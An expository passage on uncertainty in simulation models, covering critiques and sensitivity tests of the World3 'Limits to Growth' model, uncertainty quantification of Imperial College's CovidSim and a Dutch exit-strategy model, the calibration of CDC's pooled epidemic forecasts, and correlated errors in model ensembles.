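In the technology runs, each improvement happened in a single jump. Recycling cut the need for new materials by three-quarters in 1975 and then never improved, while the economy kept compounding. A University of Sussex group objected to this in *Models of doom* (Cole et al., 1973), which also includes a reply by the MIT team. *Computation and the Human Predicament*, in American Scientist, calls the Sussex critique the most carefully argued rebuttal.

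Cole and Curnow (1973) report the group's model tests in *An evaluation of the world models*. They let technology and the available resources improve continuously and found that fast enough improvement postponed the collapse indefinitely.

In the resource calculation, if output grows at r a year and technology reduces the resources needed for each unit of output by g a year, total resource use grows at r − g instead of r. With output growing at 4%, a supply that would last 250 years at today's rate of use lasts 60 years if technology doesn't improve, 90 years if it improves at 2%, and the full 250 years if it improves at 4%. At 4.5% the supply never runs out, because use shrinks by 0.5% a year and all future use adds up to only 200 years' worth at today's rate.

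A century of 4.5% annual improvement is a demanding assumption, because each unit of output would then need only about 1% of the materials it needs today. Meadows and colleagues also had evidence that such gains become more expensive as they accumulate. At one sugar-beet plant, removing organic waste cost less than $1 a pound up to 30% removal, but $60 a pound at 95%. Those figures describe the technology of one period, however, and later inventions can lower the cost at every level of removal.

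*Malthus in, Malthus out?* (Julien and Freeman, 1974) summarises the Sussex group's case against World3. The model assumed diminishing returns in farming and mining, which the MIT team justified by arguing that technical progress could no longer offset rising costs. Julien and Freeman replied that nobody knew the new long-term trends. They also thought the model left too little room for prices. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers look for substitutes. The MIT team answered that World3 models society's response to scarcity directly, so it does not need prices as an intermediate step.

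Neither side could show how fast technology would improve over the next century. The assumed rate of improvement determined whether the simulated world collapsed, but none of the runs in *The Limits to Growth* let technology improve year after year.

The economist William Nordhaus reached a similar conclusion about World2. In "World dynamics: measurement without data", Nordhaus (1973) argued that Forrester had not based the model's relationships on evidence. Changing the assumptions about population, technical change or the substitution of other inputs for scarce resources dramatically altered the model's behaviour. Bardi, who defends *The Limits to Growth*, notes that Nordhaus was criticising Forrester's book, though the attack clearly extended to the later work too. The criticism applies to World3 where the two models share assumptions, but World3 was more detailed, so Nordhaus's results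 for World2 do not directly test it.

### Sensitivity to the numbers

Meadows and colleagues argued that World3's feedback structure mattered much more than the exact numbers. They wrote that even fairly large changes in the data would alter when a collapse happened but generally not whether it happened. In *Parameter sensitivity of the Limits to Growth world model*, Vermeulen and De Jongh (1976) found that World3 was very sensitive to small changes in its parameters.

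Julien and Freeman report that the parameters for capital and resources had much larger effects than the others. In World3, industrial capital lasts 14 years on average, it takes three units of capital to produce one unit of output a year, and people consume 43% of industrial output. The same fixed figures apply to the whole world, although Julien and Freeman cite historical estimates of the capital-output ratio in industry that range from 2 to 8.

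The assumed lifetime of capital strongly affected when collapse occurred in World3. When the MIT team raised it from 14 years to 21, the simulated collapse came in 1970. They concluded that 14 years was probably right, since no collapse had happened. Julien and Freeman thought this deserved more discussion, especially as the team also recommended making goods last longer.

The effect is so large because capital compounds. With a 14-year lifetime, about 7.1% of capital wears out each year, and with a 21-year lifetime, about 4.8% does. If investment takes the same share of output either way, capital grows 2.4 percentage points a year faster with the longer lifetime. Over the period from 1900 to 1970, that difference would make capital about five times as large as it would be with the shorter lifetime, and the simulated world would reach its limits much sooner.

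As in climate models, though, errors can cancel. The true lifetime could be longer than 14 years if another assumption, such as the share of output that people consume, is also wrong.

The two claims about sensitivity are compatible because a small change in a growth rate can move a peak by decades while leaving the rise and fall intact. The runs also stop in 2100, so a collapse delayed until 2120 would not appear on the graph. Varying the inputs randomly within the data's margin of error, while keeping the equations fixed, gives population a standard deviation of about 43% of its average, but the trends remain predictable.

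### Behaviour modes and forecasts

Meadows and colleagues were looking for "behavior modes", such as steady growth, smooth levelling off, oscillation, or overshoot and collapse, and said repeatedly that they were not making exact predictions. They left the vertical scales off their graphs to discourage people from reading off numbers. They compared the problem to throwing a ball into the air. Anyone can predict that it will rise, slow down and fall, but predicting where and when it will land takes much more information.

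This is a good answer to critics who objected to a particular date or quantity. In World3's reference run, according to EncycloReader, population reaches six billion in 2000 and peaks at seven billion in 2030. The first figure was close, but the world passed seven billion in 2011 and eight billion in 2022. By the team's own standard, a peak that is too low does not refute the model's general pattern of behavior.

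The behavior mode is still a forecast, though a less precise one. *The Limits to Growth* calls a sudden and uncontrollable decline in population and industry the "most probable result" if existing trends continue. It also says that, without a major change in the system, growth will "certainly stop" within the next century.

The defence also does not answer the Sussex group, who changed the mode itself by letting the limits keep rising. If the mode depends on a disputed assumption about technology, the modeller has to defend that assumption, however vague the dates are. The ball analogy is too generous because physics and countless observations tell us that a thrown ball will fall, but nobody has seen a world economy reach its limits.

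Meadows and colleagues also acknowledged that their equations assumed families, consumers and investors would keep behaving as they had during a period of growth. They expected people to behave differently once incomes and population began to fall, but could not say how, so they treated each run as valid only up to the point where growth ends and collapse begins. On that standard, World3 is better evidence that growth will end than that a collapse will follow.

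### Comparisons with later data

Researchers have since compared the 1972 scenarios with what happened. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) summarises Graham Turner's comparisons from 2008 and 2012, in which the standard run fitted best. In *Update to limits to growth* (2021), Gaya Herrington repeated the comparison with newer data and four scenarios, and the standard run was not among the two best fits. One of those two assumed more resources than the standard run and ended in a collapse caused by pollution. The other assumed rapid technological progress and had declines but no collapse.

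In both of those scenarios, growth in industrial output and food production stops within a decade or so of Herrington's study. But the data fit the collapse scenario and the milder decline about equally well, so a government cannot use them to determine which to expect. Herrington noted that the differences between the scenarios were often still small and would grow after 2020.

The scenarios look alike for so long because the same positive loops drive all of them. Data from the years of growth can test whether the model's birth and investment rates are about right, but they contain little information about the negative loops, which have hardly begun to act. In the standard run, about 95% of the resources are left in 1970. Doubling the original stock therefore barely changes the simulated history up to then, but it changes the cause of the later collapse. A version with steadily improving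 technology could also match that history.

Nebel and colleagues searched for the parameter values that best fitted a 2005 version of World3 to the data, rather than only comparing scenarios. According to the commentary *What the World3 recalibration proves, and the one thing it cannot*, they ran the model thousands of times, varying 35 parameters to fit eight series of data. The best fit still had overshoot and collapse, with most peaks higher and a few years later than before. The lifetime of industrial capital, which had been so influential in 1972, and the delay before pollution takes effect were among the parameters that changed most.

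This was a real test in one respect, because the best-fitting parameters could have produced no collapse. But the search kept the model's equations, which contain most of the reasons for overshoot. The data also came from before the turning point, so they provided little direct evidence about the parameters that govern the decline. A stronger test would fit a rival version with continuously improving technology to the same eight series. If both versions fitted equally well, the data would not favour a collapse.

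Some supporters now treat World3 as a forecasting tool. *Are we on the Edge of Collapse?*, a response to the recalibration, argues that collapse is now close enough to forecast, as meteorologists forecast the path of a tropical storm. But meteorologists have checked their methods against many earlier storms, and there has been no earlier global collapse to check World3 against. Another recent commentary, netzero2050's *Limits to Growth Update*, reports a new evaluation that found the 1972 analysis was right about the direction of change, but that the changes are coming later and more gradually than it projected.

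The next few years should be more informative. Resilience, an environmental website, puts the start of the decline in industrial output in the mid-2020s and in population in the mid-2030s. A short fall in output would not confirm World3, since a recession or war could also cause one. Support for the model's explanation would require more specific evidence, such as mining taking a rising share of the world's capital or pollution cutting harvests before output falls. If output keeps growing for decades without those pressures, the recalibrated run will be wrong about the timing, and modellers will have to decide whether to move the peak again or question the equations.

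## CovidSim and its 940 inputs

An epidemic model's projections can be compared with real deaths within weeks, while World3's take decades to check. But people who hear that an epidemic may kill hundreds of thousands will change their behaviour, and the model's assumptions then no longer describe them. This problem arose in Britain with CovidSim, a simulation from Imperial College London. The government's scientific advisers considered its results on 16 March 2020, about a week before the first national lockdown. Researchers later ran CovidSim thousands of times with different inputs, and the spread of results still fitted the recorded deaths badly.

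### From contacts to deaths

Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020), in *Report 9*, adapted CovidSim from a model for planning against pandemic influenza. CovidSim is an individual-based model, meaning it simulates each person separately. Each person has an age, a home and often a school or workplace, assigned to match data on population density, households and commuting. An infected person can infect others at home, at school or work, or through random contacts in the community. Each of these three settings accounts for about a third of transmission.

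The speed of the epidemic depends largely on R0, the average number of people that one case infects when nobody is immune or taking precautions. Ferguson and colleagues used 2.4, based on the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan, and also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6.

The model then calculates deaths from infections. Of every 1,000 people infected in Great Britain, about 44 go to hospital and 13 of them need critical care. Half of those 13 die, as do two or three of the other hospital patients, so the infection fatality ratio is 0.9%. The ratio rises with age, from 0.002% for children under 10 to 9.3% for people over 80.

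Measures against the virus enter the model as changes in how often people meet.

| Measure | Contacts outside the home | Contacts at home |
|---|---|---|
| People with symptoms isolate for 7 days (70% comply) | Fall by 75% | Unchanged |
| Their households quarantine for 14 days (50% comply) | Fall by 75% in the community | Double |
| Everyone practises social distancing | Fall by 75% in the community and 25% at work | Rise by 25% |
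| Schools and most universities close | Rise by 25% in the community | Rise by 50% for students' families |

With no control measures and an R0 of 2.4, CovidSim projected that 81% of the population would catch the virus and 510,000 people would die in Great Britain. The model's structure affects this result. In a textbook model where everyone mixes at random, the same R0 would infect about 88%.

Ferguson and colleagues compared mitigation, which would slow the epidemic without stopping it, with suppression, which would reduce infections to a low level and keep them there. The best version of mitigation combined isolation, household quarantine and distancing for people over 70. It roughly halved deaths, but patients would still have needed at least eight times the available critical-care beds. Suppression used the measures in the table, with distancing and closures switched on when weekly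 intensive-care admissions rose above one threshold and off when they fell below another. With all four measures, total deaths over two years ranged from 5,600 to 48,000, depending on R0 and the threshold for action.

### Forecasts and conditional projections

The figure of 510,000 deaths was a conditional projection rather than a forecast. It was an estimate of what would happen with no control measures and no spontaneous changes in behaviour, a combination that Ferguson and colleagues called unlikely. They published it partly to show why the government should prevent that outcome. The much lower number of deaths after the lockdown therefore doesn't show that the projection was wrong.

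When the government published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* in June 2020, officials wrote on the report's page that the results "should not be interpreted as a forecast". But Ferguson and colleagues had repeatedly used the word "predict", so readers could easily have missed the distinction.

Treating a result as conditional can also protect it from any test. Researchers can still check inputs such as the infection fatality ratio, and they can rerun the model with the measures that people actually took and compare the results with what followed. But they cannot observe what would have happened under a different policy.

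That problem was still causing arguments six years later. Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson criticised Britain's Covid Inquiry for its claim that locking down a week earlier would have saved 23,000 lives. They said the Inquiry had presented the figure, which came from modelling by Ferguson's team, as settled fact. Regardless of the modelling's quality, the figure is the difference between actual deaths and deaths in a simulated earlier lockdown, so its uncertainty includes the model's.

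### Choosing 19 inputs

The suppression results in Report 9 gave one death toll for each combination of R0, policy and threshold. In *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*, Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021) asked how much these totals would change if the model's other inputs were uncertain too. They found 940 inputs, counting each entry in a list separately. Ferguson later said that up to 800 of these described things like the population, household sizes and hospital demand, and that the core of the model, without interventions, had only six or seven.

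Many of the inputs, such as those for vaccination, had no role in the simulations of COVID-19. With advice from the Imperial team, Edeling and colleagues chose 60 that seemed worth testing and divided them into three groups: interventions, the disease, and the places where people meet. They explored each group separately with a method that concentrates on influential inputs. For the final study, they kept the 19 inputs that the method singled out at least once.

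They gave each of the 19 a range based on data or expert judgement and treated every value in it as equally likely. These are some of them:

| Input | Report 9 value | Range tested |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before a person with symptoms isolates | 1 day | 0.5–3.5 days |
| Delay before their household quarantines | 1 day | 0.5–3.5 days |
| Community contacts that remain under distancing | 25% | 15–35% |
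| Latent period, between infection and becoming infectious | 4.59 days | 3–6 days |
| Households that comply with quarantine | 50% | 50–90% |
| Infected people who develop symptoms | 66% | 40–80% |
| Household contacts after schools close, relative to normal | 1.5 | 1.2–1.8 |

### Sampling in 19 dimensions

Testing every combination of three values for each of the 19 inputs would take 3¹⁹ runs, or about 1.2 billion. Edeling and colleagues had the computing capacity for 3,000 per policy scenario, so they used adaptive sampling, which devotes most of the runs to the inputs that most affect the results.

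The procedure starts with one run in which every input is at the middle of its range, then tries other values of each input in turn. It uses the completed runs to build a surrogate, a polynomial that estimates the model's output for untested values. It compares these estimates with CovidSim's actual output at the new points and keeps the set of points where the surrogate was most wrong. The procedure then uses the improved surrogate to choose what to test next, which may be more values of the same input or combinations of inputs that have already proved important. Inputs that hardly affect the output stay at their middle values.

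This procedure works well if only a few inputs and combinations matter, as was the case here. But it can miss an input that has no effect while the others are at their middle values, even if that input has a large effect when they are not.

The method also needs an output that changes smoothly with the inputs, but CovidSim uses random numbers to decide who infects whom. Edeling and colleagues therefore kept the random numbers fixed. They had checked that changing the random numbers produced much less variation in deaths than changing the 19 inputs did.

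### Sobol indices

Sobol indices, which divide the variance of a model's output among its inputs, come in two main kinds. The first-order index of an input Xᵢ is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y),

where Y is the output. To calculate it, fix Xᵢ at one value, average the output over all the other inputs, and repeat for other values of Xᵢ. The variance of those averages, divided by the total variance, is the index. It equals the expected share of the variance that would disappear if researchers learned the true value of Xᵢ.

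The total index also includes the input's interactions, meaning effects that depend on the values of other inputs:

Tᵢ = 1 − Var(E[Y | all inputs except Xᵢ]) / Var(Y).

Suppose a model has two independent inputs, the strength of distancing and the delay before isolation, and each has two equally likely values. It gives these death tolls:

| | Short delay | Long delay | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
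| Strong distancing | 10,000 | 20,000 | 15,000 |
| Weak distancing | 30,000 | 80,000 | 55,000 |
| Average | 20,000 | 50,000 | 35,000 |

The four results, in thousands of deaths, have a variance of 725. The averages for strong and weak distancing, 15 and 55, have a variance of 400, so the first-order index for distancing is 400/725, or 55%. The averages for short and long delays have a variance of 225, so the index for delay is 31%.

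The remaining 14% comes from the interaction. A long delay adds 10,000 deaths under strong distancing but 50,000 under weak distancing. The total indices, 69% for distancing and 45% for delay, both include this 14%, so they sum to more than 100%.

### The most influential inputs

Edeling and colleagues calculated the indices for two suppression scenarios, both of which included all four measures. In the stricter one, R0 was 2.4, and distancing and closures began when new intensive-care cases reached 60 a week and stopped when they fell to 15. In the looser one, R0 was 2.6 and the thresholds were 400 and 300.

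The latent period, the delay before isolation, and the community contacts that remained under distancing had the largest first-order indices in both scenarios. Together they accounted for about 50% of the variance in deaths in the stricter scenario and 67% in the looser one. The latent period mattered mainly at the beginning, when a longer one slows the epidemic's growth. The first-order indices of all 19 inputs summed to a little under 80% and about 90%, respectively, and interactions accounted for the rest.

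CWI, the Dutch research institute where Edeling worked, pointed out that the delay and the contacts describe human behaviour and interventions. A government can influence them, unlike the latent period. Faster testing, for example, could shorten the delay. When one of these inputs has a high index, it is something that policy could change as well as something to measure better.

As in the fishery example, the ranking of the inputs also depends on their ranges. If an input has a roughly linear effect, its contribution to the variance is proportional to the square of the width of its range. The isolation delay could vary sevenfold, from 0.5 to 3.5 days, while most of the inputs for meeting places varied by only 20% either way. If the range for the delay had been 0.5 to 1.5 days, a third as wide, the delay would have contributed about a ninth as much variance. Only nine of the 19 inputs varied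 within 20% of their baseline values, although Edeling and Crommelin say in a short account of the study that all of them did.

An input held fixed gets an index of zero, however uncertain it is. R0 was fixed within each scenario, and the infection fatality ratio was not among the 19 inputs. Report 9 gave the ratio a 95% range of 0.4% to 1.4%. If deaths without any measures are proportional to it, the projected 510,000 deaths become a range of about 230,000 to 790,000.

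### The magnification of uncertainty

In the stricter scenario, Report 9 gave 8,700 deaths, and a newer version of the code gave 9,500. The ensemble average was almost double that. Report 9's figure was near the lower edge of the central 68% of results, and there was a small chance of a death toll five or six times as high.

Part of the higher average may come from where the ranges were centred. Report 9 assumed a one-day delay before isolation and before household quarantine, but the tested ranges average two days. Some other ranges have the opposite effect, such as compliance with household quarantine, which averages 70% instead of 50%.

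Edeling and colleagues measured the magnification with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. It averaged 0.195 for the inputs. For deaths it was 0.61 in the stricter scenario and 0.39 in the looser one, so the relative uncertainty in deaths was 3.1 and 2.0 times the average for the inputs. The widely repeated statement that CovidSim magnified uncertainty by up to 300% comes from this comparison.

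The number is less alarming than it sounds, because it compares the combined effect of 19 inputs with the uncertainty of one average input. Even a model that only multiplied ten independent inputs, each with a coefficient of variation of 0.2, would produce a result with a coefficient of about 0.69, which is 3.5 times as large. The average also includes many inputs with narrow ranges and little influence. The isolation delay alone has a coefficient of 0.43, and the uncertainty in deaths was only 1.4 times that.

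The stricter scenario had the larger magnification despite far fewer deaths, because the measure is relative to the average. A government would be wrong to choose the looser policy for a more predictable death toll, since many more people would die.

In *Coronavirus*, an article for London's Science Museum, Highfield reports Ferguson's reply to the study, which was that a lopsided distribution with a long upper tail is expected when a lockdown interrupts exponential growth. For example, if infections double every 3.5 days and a lockdown begins at 1,000 infections, a lockdown a week earlier would have begun at 250, and one a week later at 4,000. The same one-week error therefore lowers the total by 750 or raises it by 3,000.

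The tail is just as important to a government when its cause is known. With all four measures, a threshold of 400 cases and an R0 of 2.4, Report 9 projected peak demand of 4,900 critical-care beds, just below the capacity of about 5,000. With an R0 of 2.6, it projected 5,600. Reporting only the first figure would hide the possibility that demand exceeds capacity. Edeling and Crommelin argue that a model's uncertainty matters most near hard limits like this.

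### Why the ensemble missed

Even the wide range of results did not match Britain's recorded deaths. The ensemble for the stricter scenario clearly gave too few deaths. By early June 2020 the official count had passed 40,000, more than four times the number Report 9 had projected over two years under that scenario. The ensemble for the looser scenario fitted better, but still poorly, and in both the simulated epidemic took off too late.

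Peter Coveney, who led the study, told Highfield that Report 9 had substantially underestimated the number of deaths. But the comparison is not entirely fair, because Britain did not follow the stricter scenario. That scenario called for distancing and closures at 60 new intensive-care cases a week, whereas Edeling and colleagues estimated that there were about 238 a week by 25 March, when all the measures were in place. They ran a third ensemble with thresholds of 238 and 46 and R0 at 2.6, but it fitted no better, so the thresholds were not the main problem.

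The timing of the epidemic was a more likely cause. Ferguson and colleagues had chosen the start of their simulated epidemic to match the deaths recorded by 14 March. People who die usually caught the virus several weeks earlier, so the estimate of current infections depends on the growth rate. Suppose the gap is three weeks. In that time, infections grow 18-fold if they double every five days and 64-fold if they double every three and a half days. With the faster growth, the same number of deaths implies about three and a half times as many current infections.

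Ferguson and colleagues had assumed that new infections were entering the country at a rate that doubled every five days. Ferguson later said that the British epidemic had been doubling every three or four days before the controls, and that hospital data in the week after the report showed it was more advanced than anyone had thought. Every member of the ensemble shared this error, so varying the 19 other inputs could not correct it.

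CovidSim also did not explicitly simulate infections in hospitals and care homes, which made up a significant part of the early spread in Britain. It had no face masks or contact tracing either, although these mattered less in March 2020. Varying the existing inputs cannot add these missing processes, though a higher contact rate elsewhere might imitate the effect of care homes on total deaths.

The poor fit shows that something outside the 19 ranges was wrong, but not whether it was the scenario or the model's structure. There is stronger evidence that the scenario was at fault. Highfield reports that Graeme Ackland and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh calibrated CovidSim to the known state of the epidemic in March and got results that matched reality reasonably well. Ferguson also said that the model did a fair job once it had suitable timings.

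Coveney was less impressed by a good fit after the event, saying that a model with so many inputs can be made to match almost any curve in hindsight. That is too strong if most of the inputs describe a fixed population, but adjusting the start date could still make up for the model's lack of care homes and reproduce the national total for the wrong reasons. Separate data on deaths in care homes and in the community would be a better test, because an adjustment that fits the total may not fit both parts.

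Edeling and colleagues did not conclude that the government should have ignored CovidSim. They noted that Ferguson and colleagues had never claimed their results would match the deaths of the following months, and had mainly argued for combining several measures. That argument depended much less on exact inputs. For R0 between 2.0 and 2.6, deaths without any measures ranged from 410,000 to 550,000, while all four measures together kept them below 50,000. The model left out voluntary changes in behaviour, which would have narrowed this gap. Those changes would have had to be very large to make mitigation safe for hospitals, since demand for critical care was eight times capacity.

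Coveney wanted modellers to publish probability distributions, as weather forecasters do. Ferguson replied that Imperial's newer models already represented the key inputs as distributions and fitted them to data. He also said that government advisers combined results from several teams' models.

### Exit strategies in the Netherlands

In a similar study, *Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis of COVID-19 exit strategies*, Gugole, Coffeng and colleagues (2021) compared four ways a country could leave lockdown: a partial relaxation to flatten the curve, contact tracing, alternating periods of lockdown and opening, and reopening one region at a time. They used a simpler individual-based model, virsim, with a million simulated people and conditions based on the Netherlands. They called a strategy robust if the peak number of intensive-care patients stayed within capacity, 109 beds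 per million people, in at least 95% of the runs.

None of the four strategies was robust. Contact tracing came closest, with about an even chance of keeping demand within capacity. These results also depended on the assumed inputs, which made the measures in the other three strategies too weak to keep demand within capacity.

Behaviour and policy again explained much of the variance in peak demand. The share of people who followed the measures accounted for at least 30% of it in all three strategies that included this input, and for about 70% when lockdowns alternated with openings. For contact tracing, how quickly infected people were found accounted for about half. Random chance in the simulation accounted for less than 5% in every strategy.

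The probability of tracing contacts before they became infectious had a small first-order index, but its total index showed that it mattered in combination with the speed of tracing. If tracing was slow, demand usually exceeded capacity, and only a high probability of catching contacts early partly offset this. A health service that looked only at first-order indices might have neglected that probability.

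Gugole and colleagues included the random numbers as an uncertain input, so they could not use the smooth surrogate that made the CovidSim study feasible. Their method needs M(p + 2) runs for p inputs and M random samples. With three inputs, 2,000 samples required 10,000 runs and still gave only a rough ranking of the inputs. For 19 inputs, the same number of samples would require 42,000 runs.

They then mapped which combinations of inputs kept hospitals within capacity. Under the partial relaxation, demand was likely to exceed capacity if fewer than about 85% of people followed the measures, or if the measures still allowed more than 35% of normal transmission. A government can use such a map to set targets. But the boundaries hold only for virsim's equations, and Gugole and colleagues note that researchers have to check those equations against independent observations or other models.

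## Epidemic forecasts pooled from many teams

Researchers could run CovidSim and virsim thousands of times with different inputs, but each was a single model, so its equations stayed the same. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) pools forecasts from dozens of teams, whose models differ in structure as well as inputs. The forecasts cover only the next few weeks, so people can soon check whether the pooled range contained the outcome.

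### How a forecasting hub works

CDC's flu forecasting programme, FluSight, began in 2013, according to the agency's *Behind the Model*. In April 2020, CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Teams from universities, companies and government submit weekly forecasts for individual states. The COVID-19 hub first collected forecasts of deaths and now collects forecasts of hospital admissions for the current week and the next three. According to *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, the hub's best contributors include statistical models that extrapolate from past numbers, machine-learning models, and epidemiological models that estimate how many people each case infects.

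The hub asked for unconditional forecasts, which should allow for every way that policy and behaviour might change (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022, *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*). Anyone can therefore compare them directly with what happened, unlike CovidSim's projection of 510,000 deaths. In practice, most teams made some assumption about the coming weeks, but only seven of the 28 models evaluated explicitly assumed that people's behaviour would change.

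Each forecast of deaths consisted of 23 quantiles, numbers that the outcome should fall below with stated probabilities from 1% to 99%. The 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles are the ends of a 95% range. Since July 2020, the hub has pooled the forecasts by taking the median of the teams' values for each quantile. If three teams put the upper end of the range at 120, 150 and 900 deaths, the pooled upper end is 150, whereas an average would give 390.

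Taking the median of the teams' forecasts limits the effect of one extreme submission, but it can also discard disagreement between teams. Suppose three teams give ranges of 90–110, 140–160 and 190–210 deaths. The median lower limit is 140 and the median upper limit is 160, so the pooled range is as narrow as each team's own, even though one team expects about 100 deaths and another about 200. Under the law of total variance, such differences between models should widen the range.

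The hubs score forecasts in a way that rewards narrow ranges but penalises misses. For a range from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the score is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance of the outcome outside the range),

and lower is better. For a 95% range, α is 0.05, so each death outside the range costs as much as 40 deaths of extra width. If the range is 400–600 and 650 people die, the score is 200 + 40 × 50 = 2,200. A range of 300–700 would have scored 400. The hubs' main measure, the weighted interval score, combines the scores for several ranges with the error of the median.

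### How often the ranges contained the outcome

Cramer and colleagues evaluated forecasts of deaths over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. Their 28 models included the pooled forecast and a simple baseline, which repeats the latest week's deaths and bases its uncertainty on past weekly changes. Across the 50 states, the pooled forecast's 95% range contained the reported deaths 90% of the time. The median for the other 26 models was about 78%, and three covered less than 35%. The baseline covered 88%, more than all but two of the 26.

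Most teams were therefore overconfident, and the pooled forecast was much less so. But a 95% range that covers 90% of outcomes still misses twice as often as it should. If the errors followed a bell curve, the range would have to be about a fifth wider to cover 95%.

The CDC's pooled flu forecasts have a similar record. In *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) calculated how often the forecasts' ranges contained the reported hospital admissions in three seasons.

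| Pooled forecasts for the states | Coverage of 50% range | Coverage of 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 deaths, 2020–21 | 53% | 90% |
| Flu admissions, 2022–23 | 46% | 81% |
| Flu admissions, 2023–24 | 51% | 92% |
| Flu admissions, 2024–25 | 61% | 91% |

National coverage of the 95% range was within two percentage points of state coverage in every flu season. The 2022–23 forecasts missed nearly four times as often as they should have, and their ranges would have needed to be about 50% wider to reach the intended coverage. Flu spread unusually early that year in many states, so their misses were not independent.

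Individual teams still tend to be overconfident. In its *season summary 2025*, Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, found that most flu models' 95% ranges were too narrow in 2024–25, and that those for COVID-19 tended to be too narrow as well. Pooled forecasts in England did better that winter. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* found that their 90% ranges often contained close to 90% of the observed values, and usually more for flu.

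### Turning points

These averages don't show when the forecasts missed. Cramer and colleagues found that the models generally forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In some waves, including ones in North Dakota and Florida, the pooled 95% range contained the outcome less than 80% of the time. In Louisiana and Michigan, it contained the outcome at least 95% of the time, but it was very wide.

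Forecasts of COVID-19 cases were much worse. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) analysed 9.7 million of them. When the winter wave began in November 2020, the pooled 95% range contained the reported number less than half the time, even one week ahead. Its coverage also fell below 50% as the Delta and Omicron variants spread. In the last case forecasts that CDC posted, in December 2021, the reported cases were outside the 95% range in most places at every forecast length.

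Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because people usually test positive before they die, so a rise in cases gives some warning. Cases have no equally clear early signal. The models also left out similar things, since only three of the 26 that Lopez and colleagues evaluated assumed that behaviour would change during the forecast period. If a new variant speeds up the epidemic and every team extrapolates from the old trend, all the forecasts are too low, and so is their median.

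The baseline always forecasts no change, so it misses the direction whenever cases are rising or falling, yet it scored better than most teams in both phases. Lopez and colleagues attribute this to its wider ranges. Most teams had more information than the baseline but lost that advantage by being too confident.

Flu forecasts had the same problem on a smaller scale. According to CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, coverage was lowest on 30 December, when hospital admissions peaked, and the pooled forecast's 50% range missed both the rise in November and the fall in January. In England, coverage dropped in mid-November 2024, when flu admissions rose earlier than expected.

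Judging forecasts only at turning points would be unfair because it would reward a model that predicted a surge every week, a point Cramer and colleagues make about their own analysis of individual waves. But the ranges are least reliable when admissions are about to surge, which matters to a hospital that uses the forecasts to plan beds.

### The value of independent errors

Dudley and Eisenberg argue that the models in the COVID-19 hub made too many of the same errors for pooling to help much. In forecasts of deaths, the pooled forecast had 34% less absolute error than the baseline, and the best single model had 33% less. On the weighted interval score, which also accounts for the forecast ranges, the improvements were 39% and 37%.

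One calculation of what pooling could achieve assumed 28 weak models, each with an error only 5% smaller than the baseline's, and errors that were independent and averaged zero. It divided 0.95 by 28 to get 0.03, a 97% improvement on the baseline. Dividing by 28 was a mistake, because averaging divides the variance by 28 but the typical error only by √28, or about 5.3. The correct result is 0.18, an 82% improvement. The hub also didn't have exactly 28 contributors, since that number includes the baseline and the pooled forecast and leaves out teams that submitted too rarely, but 82% is still far above 34%.

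The formula for correlated errors shows how quickly the benefit shrinks. The last column of this table uses models 13% better than the baseline, the median improvement in the hub.

| Correlation between errors | Improvement from pooling 28 models, each 5% better than the baseline | Each 13% better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 84% |
| 0.3 | 46% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 26% | 32% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 17% |

Dudley and Eisenberg measured an average correlation of about 0.6, for which the formula gives 32%, close to the hub's actual 34%. Some of this agreement is luck, because they measured the correlation in forecasts of cases, not deaths, and the hub uses a median instead of an average. When they sorted the case models into four groups, the average correlation within a group was 0.91. They concluded that the dozens of models were really a few families, much like the climate models with shared code.

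Incentives are one explanation for why teams' forecasts resemble each other. Teams tune their models to minimise their own errors, and forecast hubs rank them by those errors. A team that copies the leading approach can therefore rise in the rankings while adding almost no new information to the pooled forecast. Most teams also use the same counts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths.

Suppose the existing pool has a typical error of 1, and the hub can average it equally with one of two new models. The first has a typical error of 0.9, and its errors have a correlation of 0.9 with the pool's. The second has a typical error of 1.2, but a correlation of only 0.2. Adding the first reduces the combined error to 0.93 and adding the second reduces it to 0.85, so the less accurate model improves the pool more.

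Dudley and Eisenberg want hubs to publish how much each model improves the pooled forecast and how strongly the models' errors correlate. Hubs could also combine similar models first, so that a large family does not count for more than a small one, and give more weight to models whose errors differ from the others'. Modellers could look for new data or train their models to avoid the pool's existing mistakes. Dudley and Eisenberg would still require every model to beat a simple baseline.

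This is a good argument for reporting more than a ranking, but no hub could reach 82%. All the forecasts predict the same outcomes, which depend partly on events that nobody can foresee, such as a new variant. If a state reports a backlog of old deaths in one week, every forecast will be too low, however different the models are. Correlations can also change during an epidemic, as Dudley and Eisenberg acknowledge, so a hub may reward models for differences that soon disappear.

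### Shared parts in a robot simulator

Researchers can control how much the members of a neural network ensemble have in common, which nobody can do with the models used in an epidemic. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested an ensemble that simulates a four-legged robot by predicting its state 50 times a second. Its five members share a "trunk", the part of the network that processes the robot's recent history, and differ only in small output sections, so about 89% of each member's parameters are identical to the others'.

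At every step, the original software also averages the five predictions and gives all the members this average as their next input, which prevents them from drifting apart. Their spread at step 100, two simulated seconds ahead, therefore reflects only how much they disagree about one step, even though the error has accumulated over 100 steps.

Estevez Moya and colleagues tried the same kind of feedback in their ensembles of small networks and found that it kept the forecasts accurate for one or two steps longer. Such feedback can therefore slightly improve the average forecast while making the spread a much worse measure of that forecast's error.

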